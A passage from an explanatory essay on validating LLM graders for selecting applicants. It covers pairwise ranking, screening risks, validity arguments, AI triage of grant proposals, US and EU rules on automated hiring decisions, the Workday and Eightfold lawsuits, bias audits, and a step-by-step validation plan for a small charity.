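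MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that, in three earlier rounds, information from applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variance in the ratings mentors later gave. This is another reason to doubt fine distinctions near the top, and MATS calls detailed ranking within the top fifth largely guesswork.

#### Pairwise comparison

Instead of scoring each statement, an LLM can choose the better of two, and software can build a ranking from many such choices. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each applicant a strength *s*:

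probability that *i* beats *j* = *s*ᵢ ÷ (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

If A beats B in two thirds of comparisons and B beats C in two thirds, their strengths are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, and A should beat C 80% of the time. The software finds the strengths that best fit all the results. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) uses this method to rank research proposals, counting a tie as half a win for each.

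Comparison avoids the bunching of scores around 7, because the model never has to choose a number. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) argues that comparison also makes a ranking less sensitive to changes in how harshly a model judges. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that people's comparisons measure some qualities of texts more reliably than experts' direct ratings do, but notes that few studies have properly compared the two methods for LLMs.

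The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of applicants. Forty people make 780 pairs, or 1,560 calls if the LLM sees each pair in both orders. At Purdue's price per call, that would cost the charity a little over $30, but the actual cost would be somewhat higher because each prompt contains two statements. MATS's 2,203 applicants would make about 2.4 million pairs.

Organisations can compare a sample of the pairs instead. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) recovered a good ranking of research papers from less than 2% of the possible pairs. For forty applicants, though, 2% is about 16 comparisons, and linking them all into one ranking takes at least 39. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports that when only some pairs are available, the Bradley–Terry model does slightly better than counting each item's share of wins.

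The order of the two texts remains a problem. *Who can we trust?* (2026) explains that the probability that A beats B and the probability that B beats A should add up to 1, but often don't when the texts swap places. Direct comparison can also magnify a slight bias, as in Rozado's study of names.

A pairwise ranking is also relative, so someone comes first even if no applicant is good enough. If the LLM compares applicants on overall merit, it applies its own hidden weights. If it compares them on one attribute at a time, the charity gets three rankings and still has to combine them.

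#### A coarse screen followed by people

Yu and Kuncel suggest using a formula to narrow the field and letting experts choose among the top candidates. Every candidate faces the same rule at the first stage, and the experts can still notice what the formula missed. MATS's selection worked this way, as did admissions at four American universities that Dawes knew of in 1979.

The risk is in whom the screen removes, because nobody looks at them again. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* proposes a milder version for academic conferences, in which the LLM's ranking only decides which borderline papers get an extra human review. In either version, the final human choice can be as inconsistent as any other impression unless the experts also rate fixed attributes and add up the ratings.

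Whether a screen is worth that risk depends on the number of applicants. At ten minutes each, reading all 2,203 MATS applications would take about 370 hours. The charity could read its forty statements in less than seven hours, so it has little reason to reject anyone on a composite score before a person has read their statement.

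## What evidence a decision about a person requires

If the charity rejects the fellowship applicant because of her scores, it relies on several claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), the measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed setting out such claims as an argument from a person's test performance to the decision about them, and then testing each claim. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American professional bodies publish jointly, take a similar approach.

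| Claim | What it means for her 7 in competence | A study that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The score reflects the text | The model gave it for what she wrote about building software | Change one detail of a statement and score it again |
| It would recur under equivalent conditions | Another run, wording or suitable model would also give about 7 | Score the same statements with several runs, prompts and models |
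| It reflects the attribute | She is more competent than people with a 5, and doesn't just write better | Compare the scores with a work test |
| It predicts the criterion | People with a 7 do better in the fellowship than people with a 5 | Hide the scores from the selectors for a round and compare them with results a year later |
| Using it does more good than the alternative | The charity gets better fellows, or equally good ones for less work | Select some applicants with the score and others without it, at random |

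The argument is only as strong as its weakest claim. A hundred more runs would give a more precise estimate of the applicant's average score but no evidence that the score reflects competence. The charity can also reduce the evidence it needs by claiming less. If it takes the 7 to mean only that her statement describes a tool other people use, it mainly has to show that the model reads statements accurately.

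People easily forget to compare a score with the alternative once they know that it predicts something. Suppose the grader's scores correlate with the staff's at 0.5, as in the calibration example, and the charity uses them to reject half of its forty applicants unread. At ten minutes per statement, this saves three hours and twenty minutes of reading. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, it also rejects two or three of the ten people whom the staff would have ranked highest, which is a large loss for the time saved.

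### From advice to automatic rejection

How much evidence the charity needs depends on what happens to someone whose score is wrong. If staff read every statement and write down their own score before they see the model's, a wrong score from the model does little harm as long as staff feel free to ignore it. The charity then mainly has to check that the model's quotations support its score, and that staff don't simply move their scores towards the model's. The human graders in Ghana usually kept their own grade, but Norton describes recruiters who followed biased recommendations about 90% of the time.

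A score that sets the reading order can do more harm, even if it doesn't directly cost anyone a place, because readers get tired and places fill up. The charity would need evidence that the scores are repeatable and that they rank people roughly as careful readers do. It could also put a few randomly chosen statements at random positions in the queue. If low-scoring applicants do better when readers reach their statements early, the order is affecting the outcome.

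Automatic rejection needs support for every claim in the table, and for the cut-off too, because nobody will notice the mistakes. Staff can read a sample of the rejected applications, but a small sample proves little. If they read 20 from a large pool and find none that deserved to pass, up to about 14% of the pool could still deserve to pass, at 95% confidence. If they read 60 and find none, the limit is about 5%. The charity turns down only about thirty people a year, so reading enough rejected applications to check the screen would use up almost all the time it saved.

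### AI triage of grant proposals

CRANE, the British cybersecurity network, went straight to automatic rejection. Times Higher Education reported that CRANE had agreed to redo the review, and that both the network and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder that supports it, had faced criticism.

CRANE's tool may be better or worse than the models that Thelwall and colleagues tested, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how many strong proposals would be lost by rejecting half of them. Their best model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' averages. If scores follow bell curves, rejecting the half that this model scored lowest would remove about 35% of the proposals that reviewers place in the top fifth, compared with 50% for a lottery. Rejecting only the lowest tenth would remove about 4% of them. It is therefore reasonable for Thelwall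 and colleagues to suggest that LLM scores could help to pick out the weakest proposals for early rejection, but their results don't support a cut as deep as CRANE's. Thorne and colleagues similarly conclude that current LLMs may supplement human review, but that their assessments vary too much and emphasize the wrong things.

Human review can recover some applications that software would reject. According to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, La Caixa's software flagged 122 of 714 applications in the 2025 round, and human reviewers put 46 of them (38%) back. The reviewers may have been wrong in some cases, but without them all 122 would have been rejected.

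Few funders have gone as far as CRANE. DORA, a group that works to reform research assessment, reports in *Navigating AI in funding* (2026) that most funders prohibit AI in scientific triage, though several use it for administrative matching. In Wellcome's *Funders joint statement*, research funders say that they don't use generative AI to make funding decisions and that humans oversee the final ones. A proposal removed at triage never reaches a final decision, so this promise protects applicants only if it also covers the early stages. UKRI plans to test its own initial triage, which may or may not involve AI.

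### American rules on selection

The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which American federal agencies adopted jointly, connect validation to discrimination law. If a selection procedure has an adverse impact on people of one race, sex or ethnic group, the employer generally has to show that it is valid for the job. Under the agencies' rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, a pass rate below 80% of the highest group's generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

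Suppose 15 men and 25 women apply for the fellowship, and 9 men and 11 women reach the cut-off. The pass rates are 60% and 44%, and 44 ÷ 60 is 0.73, so the charity fails the test. If another run moves one man below the cut-off and one woman above it, the rates become 53% and 48%, and the ratio is 0.90. Under the Guidelines, a large gap may not count if it involves few people and isn't statistically significant. Statistical significance may also make a smaller gap count.

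The 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures still apply well to LLM graders. Under them, an employer can't use a procedure's name or promotional literature as evidence of validity, so heading a column "competence" doesn't show that the scores in it measure competence. An employer also can't justify a score for a trait such as leadership or judgement only by arguing that the test resembles the job. Agency is a similar trait, so an employer who scores it would need evidence of what the score measures or predicts. Hiring from the top of a ranked list may also require stronger evidence than using a pass mark.

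Professional guidance recommends much the same evidence even when there is no adverse impact. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), whose members develop and study hiring tests, publishes *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018). Its 2023 guidance applies the same standards to AI-based assessments as to other tests. Scores should be consistent, related to the job, fair and predictive of relevant outcomes, and developers should document their work in enough detail for others to check it.

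Federal enforcement has weakened, however. In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which concern rules that harm a protected group whatever the employer intended. According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), the Justice Department went further in a memo of 9 June 2026. It argued that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal employment regulator, conflict with Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. On 17 September, attorneys general from 14 states replied that disparate-impact liability remains valid under federal and state law. Applicants can still sue, because Title VII has explicitly provided for these claims since 1991 and a memo can't repeal it.

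Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect in July 2027. It covers firing and discipline, not hiring. According to *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), if an employer relies primarily on AI for such a decision, a human reviewer must corroborate it with other information, such as peer reviews or personnel files. The same rule would make sense for rejecting applicants, because a reviewer who only rereads the same 300 words can easily repeat the model's mistake.

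### European limits on automated decisions

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Providers must manage risks, document the system and make it appropriately accurate and robust. Organisations that use such a system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep logs and tell applicants that it is being used. A charity that writes its own scoring prompt may count as a provider, because it has put a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them for employment systems to 2 December 2027.

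Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but even then people can usually ask for human intervention and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a hiring score, so having an employee click "reject" may not take the decision outside Article 22. Britain relaxed its version of this rule in a 2025 Act that allows most automated decisions with safeguards, including human intervention on request.

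Privacy International quotes the British regulator as saying that "the degree and quality of human review" help determine whether a system makes decisions or only supports them. In the group's trial, neither platform let recruiters change the AI's score. Talenteria has since added that option, and it told the group that employers shouldn't use its tool as the sole basis for hiring or rejecting anyone.

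### Two lawsuits over hiring scores

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the maker of screening software can be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes of his applying (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday denies the claims and says its tools evaluate only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

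Judge Rita Lin has so far ruled only on whether the case can proceed, not on whether the software discriminated against anyone. She refused to dismiss the case in 2024. In June 2026 she let most of the newer claims continue, including one that the software penalises signs of disability such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

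In May 2025 she had also provisionally allowed applicants to join a group claim about age, and more than 15,000 have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up that group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments, which the court will hear on 9 March 2027. Workday argues that for most of these applicants there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored them. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

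That comparison is weak evidence that the features made no difference. Most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway, and the relevant comparison is between the rates for different groups. Workday's point about missing evidence is more serious. An applicant who wants to show that a score was unfair needs a record of who received which score and what happened next, and so does an employer who wants to show that it was valid.

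Two job applicants filed *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* in January 2026. The case is closer to LLM grading because Eightfold scores and ranks candidates with its own large language model, according to Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026). The applicants argue that Eightfold's "Match Score" is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (ZwillGen, *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA*, 2026) and that the company never gave them the disclosures the law requires. They don't allege discrimination.

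In April 2026 Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it only makes software that employers use to analyse information for their own use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The question was still open when Mills described it at the start of October. If the scores count as consumer reports, Eightfold would have to follow reasonable procedures to make them as accurate as possible, and applicants could dispute errors. An applicant could then object that a score changes from run to run, without having to prove discrimination.

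### Whether bias audits catch unreliable scores

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the best-known audit rule for hiring software. Employers must have an independent auditor check certain tools every year, publish the results and give candidates ten business days' notice. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates what share of each group scored above the median and divides each share by the highest one. The law sets no pass mark for this ratio and doesn't require evidence that the score measures or predicts anything.

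State auditors called enforcement ineffective in December 2025, but since January 2026 the city has started its own investigations and issued its first real fines, as Mills reports.

A tool that assigned scores at random would do very well in such an audit, because every group would have about the same chance of a high score. Random error can also hide a real bias. If a perfectly repeatable grader scores one group half a standard deviation too low, and the cut-off is the other group's average, the pass rates are 31% and 50%, a ratio of 0.62. Adding enough random error to lower the reliability to 0.16, the worst repeatability in the audit of interview scoring, raises the ratio to 0.84, above the four-fifths line. The bias is the same size as before, and scores in both groups now depend mostly on chance.

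Bunched scores are also a problem when comparing groups. In that audit, 77% of the ratings were "Leaning Hire", so only about 9% were above the median, and a comparison between groups would have depended entirely on that 9%.

*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* therefore argues that New York should require reliability audits as well. The argument is sound, but the paper's checklist needs revision. By the paper's count, GPT-5.4-mini meets four of the five requirements and fails only for lack of human ratings, although its intraclass correlation was 0.34. A useful reliability audit has to report both how often the scores repeat and how well they separate people.

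Pooling results across jobs can also hide bias, because a group's high pass rate in one job can offset its low pass rate in another. Sellers reports Stanford research in which a hiring tool could pass an audit of its pooled results while systematically screening out Black applicants.

### A validation plan for the charity

The charity could test its grader as follows:

1. It writes down the intended use, which is to set the reading order, and the results that would make it drop the grader.
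2. It takes all forty of last year's statements, including those of the people it rejected.
3. It scores each attribute in a separate call, with three equivalent prompts, three models and two runs of each combination. That makes 2,160 calls, or about $45 at Purdue's price. The average it plans to use should have a generalizability coefficient of at least 0.8.
4. Two members of staff score the same statements separately, without seeing the model's scores, and score twenty of them again three months later.
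5. It changes single details in ten statements, including first names and non-native phrasing, and checks that only the right scores move.
6. This year it hides the scores from the selectors. It pays twenty applicants from across the range of scores to do a short work test, and someone who hasn't seen their statements marks it. A year later, supervisors who haven't seen the scores assess the fellows.
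7. It records pass rates by group and checks whether any group does better on the work test than its scores predicted.
8. It tells applicants about the grader and lets anyone it rejects ask for a new reading by someone who hasn't seen the score. It keeps the prompt, the model version and every reply.
9. After any change of model or prompt, it scores last year's statements again. If people change places by more than random error would explain, it repeats the comparison with staff and the work test.

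A test on forty statements can show that a grader is bad, but it is too small to show that one is good. If the grader's scores correlate with the staff's at 0.5, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. The comparison between men and women is even less precise. With 15 men and 25 women, the gap of 16 percentage points between their pass rates has a margin of error of about 32 points either way. With a sample this small, the edited statements are better evidence about bias, because each one differs from its original in only one respect.

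Appeals can't replace the charity's own checks. According to Claims Journal, many job applicants don't know when employers use AI on their applications. Even those who know rarely learn their score. The charity should also read a few randomly chosen low-scoring statements without waiting for a complaint.

### The standard for human selectors

Few organisations have tested their human selectors this thoroughly. An employer may use unstructured interviews for decades without checking whether the ratings correlate with performance, even though such interviews predict performance poorly in the research that Sackett and colleagues summarise. Requiring much more evidence for a model than for interviewers could keep a worse method in use only because it is older.

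American law doesn't exempt human judgment from the need for evidence. The Uniform Guidelines cover informal interviews and unscored application forms as well as tests, so an employer whose interviewers reject far more women than men may have to justify its interviews.

The objection is a good reason to include staff in the study, as the charity's plan does. If staff prove less consistent than the grader and worse at predicting results on the work test, the charity should give the grader's scores more weight. But the lack of testing for staff doesn't justify accepting an untested grader.

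There are also reasons to be stricter with a model than with a human reader. When several organisations use the same model, its errors can affect an applicant at each of them, whereas one reader's prejudices affect only the applications that person reads. A model is also far easier to test, since it can score the same forty statements dozens of times in an afternoon.
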